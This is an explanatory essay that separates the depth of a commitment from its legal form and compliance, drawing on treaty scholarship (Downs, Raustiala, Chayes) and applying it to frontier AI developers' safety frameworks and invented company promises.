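# Depth of commitment and legal form as separate measures of an agreement's strength

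## What depth and legal form mean, and how they differ

A state or company makes a commitment when it announces how it will act, whether or not the law binds it to do so. For example, a government may promise to cut emissions by a certain year, or a company may promise to test a product before selling it. A commitment's legal form covers whether it is legally binding and what provisions it contains for monitoring and for responding to breaches. Its depth is how far it requires a party to depart from what that party would have done without it. A legally binding commitment with strong provisions for monitoring and responding to breaches can still have no depth, if it requires only what the party would have done anyway.

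Suppose an AI developer makes two promises. In a contract with a government agency, it promises to keep running, on every public model, a filter it already uses to block requests for help with building biological weapons. The contract specifies how many minutes of downtime are allowed, gives an outside inspector access to the logs and sets a fine for each day of lapse. In a blog post, the company writes that it intends to move towards security strong enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Its current security is nowhere near that level, and getting there would be expensive and would slow its researchers down.

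Which promise is stronger depends on what "stronger" means. A lawyer who had to sue over one of them would readily pick the filter promise. Someone who wants the company to behave differently next year has more reason to care about the security promise, if the company means it. A single score for strength has to combine these two meanings or leave one out.

### Depth and the baseline

The definition of depth comes from work on treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that states may comply with most treaties because most treaties require little of them. They defined a treaty's depth as the size of the change it demands in states' conduct, compared with how those states would have acted if there had been no treaty. The baseline is the estimate of what a party would have done. For a tariff treaty, it is the tariff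 that would exist with no treaty.

Let *b* be the baseline level of something harmful and *r* the highest level that the commitment permits. Depth is then *b* − *r* when *r* is below *b*, and zero otherwise. If a factory that would discharge 100 tonnes of waste a year promises to stay under 70, its commitment has a depth of 30. If it promises to stay under 120, the depth is zero, however formal the promise.

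Nobody observes *b*. Where no trustworthy theoretical estimate exists, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the status quo at the time of signing or a prediction from the year-to-year trend before it. They call both crude, and the two can differ widely. If a factory's discharges stand at 100 tonnes and are falling by 5 tonnes a year, a promise to reach 80 tonnes in five years is a cut of 20 tonnes from the status quo. But it requires nothing beyond the existing trend, which would bring discharges down to 75 tonnes by then. A business-as-usual projection is a more elaborate baseline that carries a quantity forward on stated assumptions about growth and policy. For example, an energy ministry might forecast emissions in 2030 on the assumption that the economy grows by 2 percent a year and parliament passes no new climate law.

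The filter promise has the same problem. The company already runs the filter, but the promise has zero depth only if the company would have kept running it anyway. If competition would have led the company to switch the filter off in two years, the baseline is a future without a filter, and the promise has depth. Anyone assessing a promise to maintain existing practice should make this check before dismissing it as empty.

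The same treaty can also be deeper for one party than for another. A 10 percent cap on tariffs is deep for a state that would otherwise charge 40 percent, but it has no depth for a state that would charge 8 percent anyway.

### Compliance without effect

Compliance is conduct that matches what the commitment requires, whatever caused it. A driver doing 50 miles per hour under a 55 limit complies, even if she never saw the sign. Effectiveness is the change in conduct that the commitment caused. If the sign makes another driver slow from 75 to 65, its effect is 10 miles per hour, even though he still does not comply.

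In the notation above, let *a* be the actual level. The party complies if *a* is no higher than *r*. The effect is *b* − *a*, provided the baseline is right. So when *r* is at or above *b*, a party can carry on as before and still comply, with an effect of zero.

Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, gives the international whaling agreements as a real example of this. For most of their history, the total catch quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch anyway. Recorded compliance was nearly perfect, and the quotas changed almost nothing. Actual compliance may have been lower, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data and may have gone well over its quotas. The Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise obliges many states not to build nuclear weapons that they were not building in the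 first place.

When the economies of the Soviet successor states collapsed, pollution fell along with output, and the states came into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties that their governments had done nothing to carry out. The baseline had moved after signing, so a limit that might have required painful cuts from a working economy now required none. Raustiala expected the violations to return with economic growth unless production methods also changed, which is a good reason to distrust a compliance figure from a single year.

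A commitment can also change conduct even when parties routinely break it. In the late 1980s, ozone pollution in Los Angeles could exceed the federal limit on 180 days a year. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that it would do so on fewer than sixty days in 1999. The city was still out of compliance, but its air was much better. Raustiala concedes that other causes may have contributed, though he thinks the Clean Air Act deserves real credit.

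Montana provided something closer to an experiment when it replaced its numerical daytime speed limit with a requirement to drive reasonably. Raustiala cites a study by King and Sunstein in which the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months. Most residents drove much as before. The old limit seems to have restrained a small group of very fast drivers. But some of the new speeders came from other states, perhaps attracted by the lack of a limit, so the figures probably overstate how much individual drivers sped up.

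Raustiala concludes that evidence of compliance "without more is largely meaningless". That is a little strong, since a breach does at least show that someone broke a promise. But Raustiala is right about the inference people usually want to make, since a good compliance record can show that an agreement is useful only when compared with a baseline.

Depth and effectiveness are easy to confuse because both are measured against the baseline. Depth is what the commitment requires, which one can estimate on the day of signing, while effectiveness is what the party then did because of it. A company that promises an expensive security programme and never starts it has made a deep commitment with no effect.

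### Legal form and legalization

The vocabulary for legal form comes mostly from international law. Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) separates legality, structure and substance. Legality is whether a commitment is legally binding. Raustiala calls a binding agreement a contract and a non-binding one a pledge, so the developer's deal with the agency is a contract and its blog post is a pledge. Structure is the provisions for monitoring a commitment and responding to breaches, such as the inspector and the daily fine. Legality and structure together make up legal form. Substance is what the commitment requires, including its depth, which is greater for building security that does not yet exist than for keeping an existing filter.

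*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) uses an older and finer-grained scheme, which divides legalization into obligation, precision and delegation. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of law. Unconditional language creates the strongest obligation. For example, the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes a mission's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Treaties with escape clauses rank lower. Most arms control agreements, for instance, let a party withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Binding texts that only require a party to "endeavor" to do something rank lower still, and documents whose signatories expressly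 deny any intent to be bound rank lowest.

Precision is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require, authorize or forbid. For example, the labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement has a very imprecise requirement that its parties "provide for high labor standards".

Delegation is how much authority the parties have given third parties to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. It is high when a court's rulings bind the parties, and very low when the parties bargain in a forum where they can reject any proposal without giving legal reasons.

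For brevity, Abbott and colleagues also code each dimension as high or low, and place real instruments in the eight combinations. The table below reproduces four of their codings, along with the two invented promises, coded the same way.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) | High | High | High |
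| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances, 1987 | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, 1985 | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security, 1975 | Low | High | Low |
| The filter promise (invented) | High | High | High |
| The security promise (invented) | Low | Low | Low |

The table's three columns, alone or combined, don't measure how much each instrument requires. The filter promise gets the same row as the world's intellectual property rules, though it only obliges the company to carry on as it is. Abbott and colleagues left out this measure on purpose. They treat substantive content and legalization as distinct characteristics, and point out that a conference declaration with no legal force could have exactly the same content as a binding treaty. They also keep compliance out of the definition so that researchers can use it to investigate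 whether legalization improves compliance. The same reasoning applies to depth, because if "highly legalized" already meant "demanding", it would make no sense to ask whether states accept binding rules only when the rules are easy.

Precision is probably the easiest of the three dimensions to mistake for depth, because an exact number looks demanding. Abbott and colleagues give a counterexample, which they credit to the legal scholar Fred Schauer. If drivers would normally do 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour slower than normal, a precise limit of 55 changes nothing for them, while the vague instruction "drive slowly" brings them down to 40.

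They don't think this usually happens, though. Unless the parties have delegated interpretation to someone else, a general rule tends to give each party room to read it in its own favour. The security promise has this weakness, because "move towards" could mean anything from a better lock on the server room door to a rebuild of the company's computing infrastructure over several years. Its depth is best stated as a range, from almost nothing to a great deal, and with no outside interpreter the company picks the point that suits it. Vague wording can therefore let the party that made a commitment choose its depth, but it does not make the commitment shallow.

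### Depth and adequacy

A commitment is adequate if meeting it would solve the problem or hold the risk to an acceptable level. If *s* is the highest safe level, the commitment is adequate when *r* is no higher than *s*, whatever the baseline *b*.

Suppose the fish in a river survive as long as no more than 30 tonnes of waste enter it each year. A factory that would otherwise discharge 100 tonnes a year promises to discharge no more than 60. Its commitment has a depth of 40 tonnes, but the fish still die. On a similar river, a factory that would discharge only 20 tonnes anyway promises not to exceed 20. Its commitment has no depth, but it is adequate because the fish survive. Ranking the factories by depth alone would place the first above the second, largely because the first would have discharged so much waste without a commitment.

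"Shallow" is a description, not necessarily a criticism. Downs and colleagues say there is nothing inherently wrong with treaties that require only modest departures from what states would have done without them. Where existing practice is good enough, a promise to continue it may be all that anyone needs, and it can reassure others who cannot know what the party would otherwise do.

The literature does not always distinguish between these ideas. Raustiala notes that an "effective" rule, in the common-sense meaning, is one that solves the underlying problem. He prefers to measure changes in behaviour, because analysts often cannot disentangle the many things that affect whether a complex international problem gets solved. Downs and colleagues first describe depth relative to an ideal, as the share of the collective benefits of perfect cooperation that an agreement captures. They then switch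 to departure from the baseline because the ideal treaty is so hard to identify. Judging adequacy is difficult for the same reason, since somebody has to specify *s*. A biologist can make a reasonable estimate for fish in a river, but when a risk has never materialized, people who agree on all the facts about a commitment may still disagree about whether it is adequate.

### Frontier AI safety frameworks

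Much of the current interest in scoring commitments concerns frontier AI safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on how they will assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, dates the idea to 2023 and counts twelve companies that have published a framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A framework typically names dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets out how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will apply if it finds them. The industry's own guidance, the Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describes safeguards in terms of adequacy, as reducing risk "to an acceptable level".

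*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives several practical reasons for outsiders to score these texts. If one company has committed to a measure, its rivals find it harder to claim that the measure is impractical. Low marks can embarrass a company into improving, and they show regulators and investors where the gaps are. Repeated scoring also shows whether a company's commitments weaken from one version to the next. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, starting in September 2023.

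California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026 according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A pledge that was voluntary in December 2025 could therefore expose a company to a fine a month later, even though the conduct it required had not changed.

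## Why high compliance can be a sign of shallow commitments

In the early 1990s, some international lawyers and political scientists argued that states mostly keep their treaty commitments, for reasons that have little to do with the threat of punishment. Downs and colleagues called this group the managerial school because it treated breaches as problems to manage, not offences to punish. If the school was right, governments could agree to much more ambitious treaties without worrying about how to enforce them. Downs and colleagues replied that states might be keeping their commitments because the commitments were shallow.

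### What the managerial school claims

Abram Chayes, a law professor at Harvard, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former under secretary of the US Air Force, wrote the school's best-known article, *On Compliance* (1993). They assume that states generally tend to comply, and give three reasons. Following an existing rule takes less of officials' time than working out the costs and benefits each time it applies. States can refuse to sign treaties that go against their interests, and they often spend years negotiating the ones they do sign. And officials, like most people, generally feel obliged to obey the law.

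Chayes and Chayes think that when states do fall short, they are seldom cheating deliberately. Sometimes the treaty's text is ambiguous. For example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main postwar trade treaty, prohibited import quotas. When American steel producers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers invented the "voluntary restraint agreement", under which Japanese producers agreed to limit their own sales. Chayes and Chayes leave open whether this broke GATT's rules.

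Sometimes a state lacks the capacity to do what it promised. Any government can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but one that promises to cut sulphur dioxide by 30 percent has to change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. A state can also fall short because the social and economic changes that a treaty calls for take years, or because unexpected changes get in the way.

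The school therefore recommends better procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency about what each party is doing. Its members expected little from sanctions, which Chayes and Chayes describe as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful efficacy. Downs and colleagues also quote two political scientists from the school, Ronald Mitchell and Oran Young. Mitchell argued that states that retaliate by breaking the treaty themselves harm everyone who has complied and may barely hurt the violator. Young thought enforcement arrangements were "not of much use in international society".

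Downs and colleagues describe good compliance as the managerial school's central empirical finding, but Chayes and Chayes treat the propensity to comply as a working assumption, which they find useful for studying how to improve compliance. They say that nobody can measure the overall level of compliance, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. People outside the managerial school also claim that states usually comply. Simmons, a political scientist, notes that even some leading realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, would admit that compliance with international law is fairly widespread. Downs and colleagues accept this too, but object to the conclusion that enforcement is therefore unimportant.

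### The school orchestra

To explain the objection, Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, where orchestras now hold 75 percent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She hears about the same small number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals don't improve orchestras.

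Parties to an agreement can achieve high compliance by committing only to what is easy for them to do. Similarly, an orchestra that has cut its rehearsals can avoid embarrassing mistakes by playing Haydn instead of Mahler. We can learn very little about the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless we account for the difficulty of the music, and compliance rates need the same adjustment for the depth of the commitments.

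States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect everyone to violate, so existing treaties are not a random sample of possible ones. This selection problem makes compliance rates hard to interpret. Suppose two states could sign any of ten treaties, ranging from trivial to painful, and would keep only the four easiest without enforcement. Knowing this, they sign only those four, and compliance is 100 percent without any punishment. They never signed the other six because there was no enforcement, so their perfect record doesn't show that they could keep those treaties without it.

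Now suppose the two states set up a court with real powers, sign eight of the treaties and break one. Their compliance rate falls to 88 percent, though they now keep seven treaties instead of four. Cooperation can therefore increase even as the compliance rate falls, because states that take on harder commitments will probably break more of them.

Depth in this argument corresponds to the difficulty of a piece of music. In practice, Downs and colleagues measure it as departure from a baseline (the status quo at signature or the earlier trend) rather than as the share of the available joint gains that a treaty captures. They warn that this measure can mislead in policy areas where there is little to gain from cooperating. In those areas, a treaty may capture all the available gains with only a small departure from the baseline, and it will still look shallow.

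### Why deeper commitments need stronger punishments

The orchestra story shows why a compliance rate is hard to interpret. To show that deeper treaties also need more enforcement, Downs and colleagues use a model in which two states set tariffs on each other's goods. The states face a prisoners' dilemma. Both do better if both keep tariffs low than if both raise them, but each gains by raising its own tariff, whatever the other does.

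Without a treaty, each state charges a tariff of 100 percent. A treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount. If one state cheats, the other abandons the treaty for a set number of periods, and both return to high tariffs. Each state values a payoff one period from now at 95 percent of the same payoff today (a discount factor of 0.95). Cheating is not worthwhile if a state would lose at least as much from the punishment as it would gain by cheating.

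In this model, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as the required cut grows. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent needs a punishment of two periods. The deepest treaty the states can sustain, even with permanent punishment, cuts tariffs by 37.19 percent, which leaves them at about 63 percent. A treaty to halve tariffs would fail because a state would gain more from cheating than it would lose from permanent punishment.

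The punishment need not match the harm the cheating state did to the other, take the same form as the breach, or appear in the treaty. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective punishments are often decentralised, as when one government threatens trade measures under its domestic law. Their model therefore links depth to the size of the expected punishment, not to whether the treaty is binding or what its enforcement clauses contain.

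The exact figures depend on the payoffs in the model. In a simpler case, two countries share a lake, and each promises to cut its pollution by *x*. Each country's cut benefits the other by *bx* and costs the country making it *cx*²/2. If both comply, each gains *bx* − *cx*²/2 per period. Their combined gain is largest when *x* = *b*/*c*.

A country that skips its cut for one period still enjoys the other's cut and saves its own cost, so it gains an extra *cx*²/2. The other country responds by making no cuts for some number of periods. During each of them, both lose the *bx* − *cx*²/2 that they would have had under the treaty. Let *S* be the sum of the discount factors for those periods. For two periods with a discount factor of 0.3, *S* is 0.3 + 0.09 = 0.39. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

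*cx*²/2 ≤ *S*(*bx* − *cx*²/2),

which rearranges to

*x* ≤ 2*bS* / (*c*(1 + *S*)).

With *b* = *c* = 1, the joint optimum is a cut of 1. At a discount factor of 0.3, the largest sustainable cut is 0.46 with one punishment period, 0.56 with two and 0.60 with permanent punishment. The table shows the results for several depths.

| Cut by each country | Gain to each per period if both comply | Share of the available joint gain | Extra gain from cheating once | Shortest punishment that deters cheating |
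|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 19% | 0.005 | One period |
| 0.3 | 0.255 | 51% | 0.045 | One period |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 75% | 0.125 | Two periods |
| 0.6 | 0.420 | 84% | 0.180 | Permanent |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 100% | 0.500 | None is enough |

At a cut of 0.1, cheating gains almost nothing, so even a mild threat is enough to deter it. Doubling the cut quadruples the temptation to cheat but less than doubles the treaty's benefit. The table also shows how the two notions of depth differ. A cut of 0.5 is half the ideal cut but captures three quarters of the gain. If cutting pollution were twice as expensive, the ideal cut would itself be 0.5, and the same promise would capture all the gain.

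In this example, deeper cuts need stronger punishments at any discount factor, but the ceiling on cuts is low because a discount factor of 0.3 describes very impatient countries. With the tariff model's discount factor of 0.95, one period of punishment would sustain a cut of 0.97, and two periods would be more than enough for the full optimum. In the tariff model itself, two periods sustain only a 5 percent cut. In general, deeper commitments need stronger punishments, but how severe these must be depends on how much the parties could gain from cheating and how much they care about the future.

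The length of a period also matters, because a country that cheats keeps gaining until it is detected. At a discount factor of 0.95 a year, a payoff takes about 23 years to shrink to 0.3 of its value. If a breach could stay hidden for that long, even patient countries would behave like the impatient ones in the table. Better monitoring shortens the delay before punishment, so the same punishment deters more. Transparency, the managerial school's favourite remedy, therefore also works in the enforcement model, but only if punishment follows detection.

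### Arms control, trade and tankers

Downs and colleagues could not observe states' payoffs directly, so they looked for two other kinds of evidence. The first was treaties that changed states' course dramatically without enforcement. There should be many of these if enforcement matters little, but if it matters, they should be rare or often violated. The second was the reasons states break treaties. Treaties that tempt their parties to cheat may be scarce, but they should make up a larger share of broken treaties than of treaties overall, so the selection problem should affect evidence from violations less.

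The first kind of evidence comes from American arms control agreements since 1945. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze the number of American and Soviet launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. But the United States was not building any, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it had under construction. Both countries could also add submarine-launched missiles and improve the missiles they had.

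SALT II, which followed in 1979, required real reductions in launchers and bombers but let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40 percent by 1985. Downs and colleagues also count the cruise missiles that each bomber could carry, and find that the treaty allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. In an arms race, a limit above the current level can still be deep if the parties would otherwise have built even more, so the earlier trend is a better baseline than the status quo. SALT II looks shallow on this baseline as well, since the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat found its limits remarkably compatible with the weapons programmes both sides had already planned.

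The agreements from the end of the Cold War are harder to reconcile with the argument. One eliminated intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles in Europe, another greatly reduced conventional forces there, and START cut the strategic delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 percent and warheads by 40 percent. These cuts are deep measured against either the status quo or the trend, and Downs and colleagues accept that some deep agreements lack enforcement provisions. But they doubt that these agreements are as deep as they look, because both baselines reflect a Soviet political system that no longer existed. They say nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

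This is a reasonable doubt, but the dates weaken it. The two governments signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, four years before the Soviet Union dissolved. For the treaty to be shallow, the Soviet leadership must already have wanted to give up the missiles by then. That may well be true, but showing it takes historical evidence. Without such evidence, one could call almost any deep treaty shallow by assuming that the parties had changed their minds before signing.

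Trade commitments, for example, became deeper over time. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a panel's report, and members authorised sanctions only once in the treaty's history. The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization (WTO), reduced many of the worst trade barriers and made punishment much harder to avoid. Panel reports now took effect unless the members unanimously rejected them, and if a country neither withdrew an offending practice nor paid compensation, retaliation would be authorised automatically.

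Downs and colleagues believe the negotiating history shows that states would not have accepted the deeper cuts without stronger enforcement. They see the same pattern in Europe, where member states strengthened the European Court of Justice as they deepened integration in the Maastricht Treaty. Both cases fit the model, but governments that had become keener on free trade might have wanted lower barriers and a stronger court for the same reason, so their arriving together doesn't prove that one required the other.

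The violations give the argument better support. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, was perhaps the most ambitious arms control agreement, and it had the most compliance problems. It capped aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers at 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent. Vagueness can't explain ships that were thousands of tons over a numerical limit, though the treaty was vague about some other things, such as what counted as a naval base. A lack of capacity can't explain them either, since a smaller ship takes less capacity to build.

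GATT violations were also hard to blame on confusion. Europe subsidised its oilseed producers, the United States restricted sugar imports, Japan restricted beef and citrus imports, and Canada restricted exports of unprocessed salmon and herring. Downs and colleagues attribute most such violations to domestic interest groups and the political rewards for protecting them. They also note that the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to GATT between 1974 and 1994.

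Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, suggests that politicians deliberately gave GATT weak penalties. They expected free trade to benefit them in most years, but knew that in a severe recession the demand for protection could become too politically damaging to refuse. They could not say in advance exactly when this would happen, and an escape clause that anyone could use at will would have invited abuse. So they agreed to penalties high enough to discourage routine cheating and low enough to accept in an emergency. On this account, the weak penalties also limited how deep the treaty could go.

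The tanker case comes from work by Mitchell, within the managerial school itself. From 1954 to 1978, an international regime tried to limit how much oil tankers discharged at sea, but discharges ran at roughly three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 negotiators instead required tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which keep ballast water apart from the oil. Owners had strong reasons not to install the tanks, which were expensive and reduced cargo space, yet compliance was almost perfect.

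The managerial school credits this success to transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues stress that ports could detain or turn away ships without the required certificate, and that a single day of detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Because inspection became easier and penalties became heavier at the same time, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed. But the case does show that high compliance is not always a sign of a shallow commitment, because owners complied with a rule that required them to spend money they would otherwise have kept.

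Downs and colleagues present these cases as counterexamples to a sweeping claim, not as a representative sample of violations. The cases therefore show that enforcement sometimes matters, but not how often.

### How far the link between depth and enforcement extends

The model applies only where parties have something to gain from cheating. Downs contrasts these cases with coordination games, in which neither side can do better by abandoning an agreement on its own. For example, if a bank ignored the rules for transfers between countries and used its own message format, its payments would fail.

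A coordination agreement can be deep, requiring a large change from existing practice, and still need little enforcement. If a country that drives on the left agrees with its neighbours to switch to the right, every driver has to change, but afterwards nobody gains by switching back. Depth predicts the need for enforcement only when it also indicates how much a party would gain by cheating. It usually does for pollution limits and tariff cuts, because each party would prefer to avoid the burden while the others continue to bear it.

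States can also come to want what the treaty requires. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation and compliance than dispute resolution and enforcement put together. They defend their focus on enforcement on the practical grounds that nobody knows how to produce such changes on demand, and that the changes can also undermine cooperation. For instance, the regime against the spread of nuclear weapons began to weaken as the weapons became relatively cheaper.

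When preferences change in a treaty's favour, the baseline of what states would do without the treaty falls, as it did when the Soviet successor states' economies collapsed. High compliance is then poor evidence of how deep the commitment was at signature.

Defining enforcement is a harder problem. Downs includes anything meant to offset the gain from cheating, such as the loss of a promised loan, exclusion from other agreements, or damage to the state's reputation. International lawyers tend to mean the penalties in the treaty text, and this difference accounts for much of the disagreement. For example, Chayes and Chayes argue that if the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system in violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States would have reacted with hostility across the board and cooperation would have suffered for years. They give this as evidence that states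 take legal norms seriously, but under Downs's definition such a reaction is enforcement.

The broad definition of enforcement is sensible, because a government that fears for its reputation has something to lose. But it makes the theory flexible and therefore difficult to test, as Downs acknowledges. If a deep treaty with no penalties succeeds, one can always say that reputation enforced it. The broad definition also means that a non-binding pledge with no inspectors or fines may still be strongly enforced if the party cares enough about its standing, so a reader cannot judge the enforcement from the text alone.

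The managerial school's observation that states rarely impose punishments doesn't settle whether enforcement matters, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. Counting informal settlements doesn't help either, because states may settle with the formal process in mind, as defendants do in a plea bargain. Downs therefore turned to what states write into their treaties. In fifty environmental agreements, he found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the strength of enforcement, though he calls his measure of depth crude.

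### How strong the managerial school's answers are

Downs argues that the ambiguity and incapacity the school blames for breaches can themselves be deliberate, which leaves more room for cheating than the school's account seems to allow. Negotiators may write a vague clause because they could not agree on a precise one and still wanted the credit for a treaty. If the vagueness were accidental, states should be eager to clear it up once a dispute arose, and should usually find it easy. Capacity is also partly a matter of choice, since politicians often find money for oversight after a scandal. And if the usual response to a breach is financial help, other governments may decide that complying is less urgent.

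The steel agreement that Chayes and Chayes offer as an example of ambiguity fits this reply rather well, because the American lawyers knew what the GATT rule was for and looked for a way around it. But the reply shouldn't replace the whole explanation. A poor country may have no inspectors because it can't afford them, and threatening it with sanctions won't change that.

Chayes and Chayes have a stronger answer. They think governments often discover their interests while negotiating a treaty, as ministries argue with each other, scientists report and other countries object. If so, how deep a treaty appears depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a government enters talks with no plan to limit a chemical, learns during three years of meetings how harmful it is, and starts cutting before it signs. The treaty requires little beyond the status quo at signature, but the whole process may have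 changed a great deal compared with what the government would have done without negotiations. Downs and colleagues count the Montreal Protocol as shallow partly because most of the cuts came before ratification, and this reasoning is open to the same objection.

The two sides disagree less about selection than their quarrel suggests. Three years before the orchestra analogy appeared in print, Chayes and Chayes wrote that important parties may refuse strict rules when they doubt that everyone will comply, and that the result may be a looser agreement. They were less troubled by this because they thought a loose agreement could be the start of more serious and concerted attention to the problem. Downs is sceptical that this happens reliably, and cites data on 21 environmental agreements.

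As an alternative, Downs and colleagues suggest beginning with only those states that will not often need to break the agreement, so that they can set and enforce a deeper standard. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, offers some theoretical support, proving that in one version of the prisoners' dilemma with many players, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation without outside enforcement. What counts as small depends on the problem, so three countries may be too many or two hundred few enough. Downs and colleagues say they do not know whether states really must choose between a deep agreement and a broad one.

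## Raustiala's separation of legality, substance and structure

Raustiala treats legality, substance and structure as separate choices, each of which states make in light of the other two. He does this to explain why governments negotiating a treaty argue over whether it should be legally binding, which hardly mattered in the model that Downs and colleagues used. An agreement can be a legally binding contract or a nonbinding pledge, its substance can be deep or shallow, and its structure can be strong or weak. He thinks legality has only two values. Substance and structure vary by degree, and he divides each in two only for clarity.

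### Changing one property at a time

Presidents Bush and Putin had each announced cuts in nuclear weapons before they signed the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty in May 2002. The White House said that the treaty codified those cuts. It turned two pledges into a contract with much the same content. The cuts were deep relative to the arsenals of the day, but the treaty may have required very little beyond what the presidents would have done anyway. It did make it harder for them to change their minds.

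Contracts also differ in depth. The WTO agreements and the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change are both binding, but the WTO agreements obliged governments to lower trade barriers, while the Convention set no firm limit on emissions.

Pledges can be deep too. The United States and the Soviet Union ended the Cuban missile crisis with an informal agreement, under which the Soviet Union shipped home missiles it had just installed. In 2004 the Paris Club, a group of creditor governments, agreed to cancel 80 percent of the debt Iraq owed its members. The club's agreements are non-binding, although the creditors usually then negotiate binding accords with the debtor. Iraq might never have repaid some of that money, so the commitment was probably less deep than the figure suggests.

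An agreement's legal form does not determine its structure either. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, issues recommendations with no legal force but closely monitors whether governments follow them. Simmons credits much of the task force's success to that monitoring. Many treaties are legally binding but have weak monitoring or none.

Raustiala expects that when a contract is deeper for some parties than for others, the difference will depend on their power. Strong states can shape the text to suit themselves, so weak states usually take on deeper commitments than strong ones, a difference that an average would hide. The states that would have to change most are also the least likely to join.

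### The quarrel over soft law

Lawyers often use "soft law" for international commitments that seem weaker than an ordinary treaty. Raustiala objects that the term covers several different weaknesses. Some lawyers mean by it that an agreement is not legally binding, which is a matter of legality. Others mean that a binding treaty only urges its parties to act, which is a matter of substance. The lawyer R. R. Baxter applied the term to commitments that nobody can enforce, which has more to do with structure.

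The label "soft" can therefore cover nearly opposite agreements. The 1988 Basel Accord set a minimum capital standard for banks of 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, but the committee that wrote it says its conclusions were never intended to have legal force. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights is a binding treaty, but it requires governments to work progressively towards rights such as housing and health as far as their resources allow. Calling both "soft" hides how much more room the Covenant leaves for dispute about what it requires.

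Domestic lawyers don't treat legality as a matter of degree. Under an American statute on hostages abroad, the president must use such means as he thinks "necessary and proper", short of war, to free them. The wording leaves him a great deal of discretion, but nobody concludes that the statute is only partly law. Raustiala adds that many rules of constitutional law are still law even though courts will probably never enforce them. He borrows a point from David Hume, who thought half-obligations natural in everyday life but absurd in law.

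Critics of this sharp line between binding and nonbinding agreements often cite a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain. The International Court of Justice held that notes each state had exchanged with Saudi Arabia amounted to a treaty between the two of them. Raustiala calls such cases highly unusual. Because the court found a treaty, the case doesn't really show that an agreement can be half binding, but it does show that governments may not know in advance what a court will decide. A government that sees a 40 percent chance of losing such a case has some reason to act as if the agreement were binding, so the incentive legality creates can vary by degree even if every agreement is either binding or not.

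Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the scholars behind the legalization scheme, defend a continuum between hard and soft law. They reserve "hard law" for precise, legally binding obligations with suitable authority delegated to third parties. Law becomes softer as any of these elements weakens. They think states often have good reasons to prefer softer arrangements, which are easier to reach, intrude less on sovereignty, help states with different interests compromise, and leave room to learn when nobody knows how a problem will develop.

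Raustiala's charge applies less to their account than to the loose use of "soft law", because their account records each dimension separately. Under it, the Basel Accord would be coded as low in obligation and high in precision, and the Covenant as high in obligation and low in precision. The confusion returns when someone combines the dimensions into one scale and then asks whether soft law works. Guzman and Meyer, in *International Soft Law*, say scholars have not agreed on why states use soft law, or even whether it is a coherent category.

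### Why governments choose contracts and what they trade away

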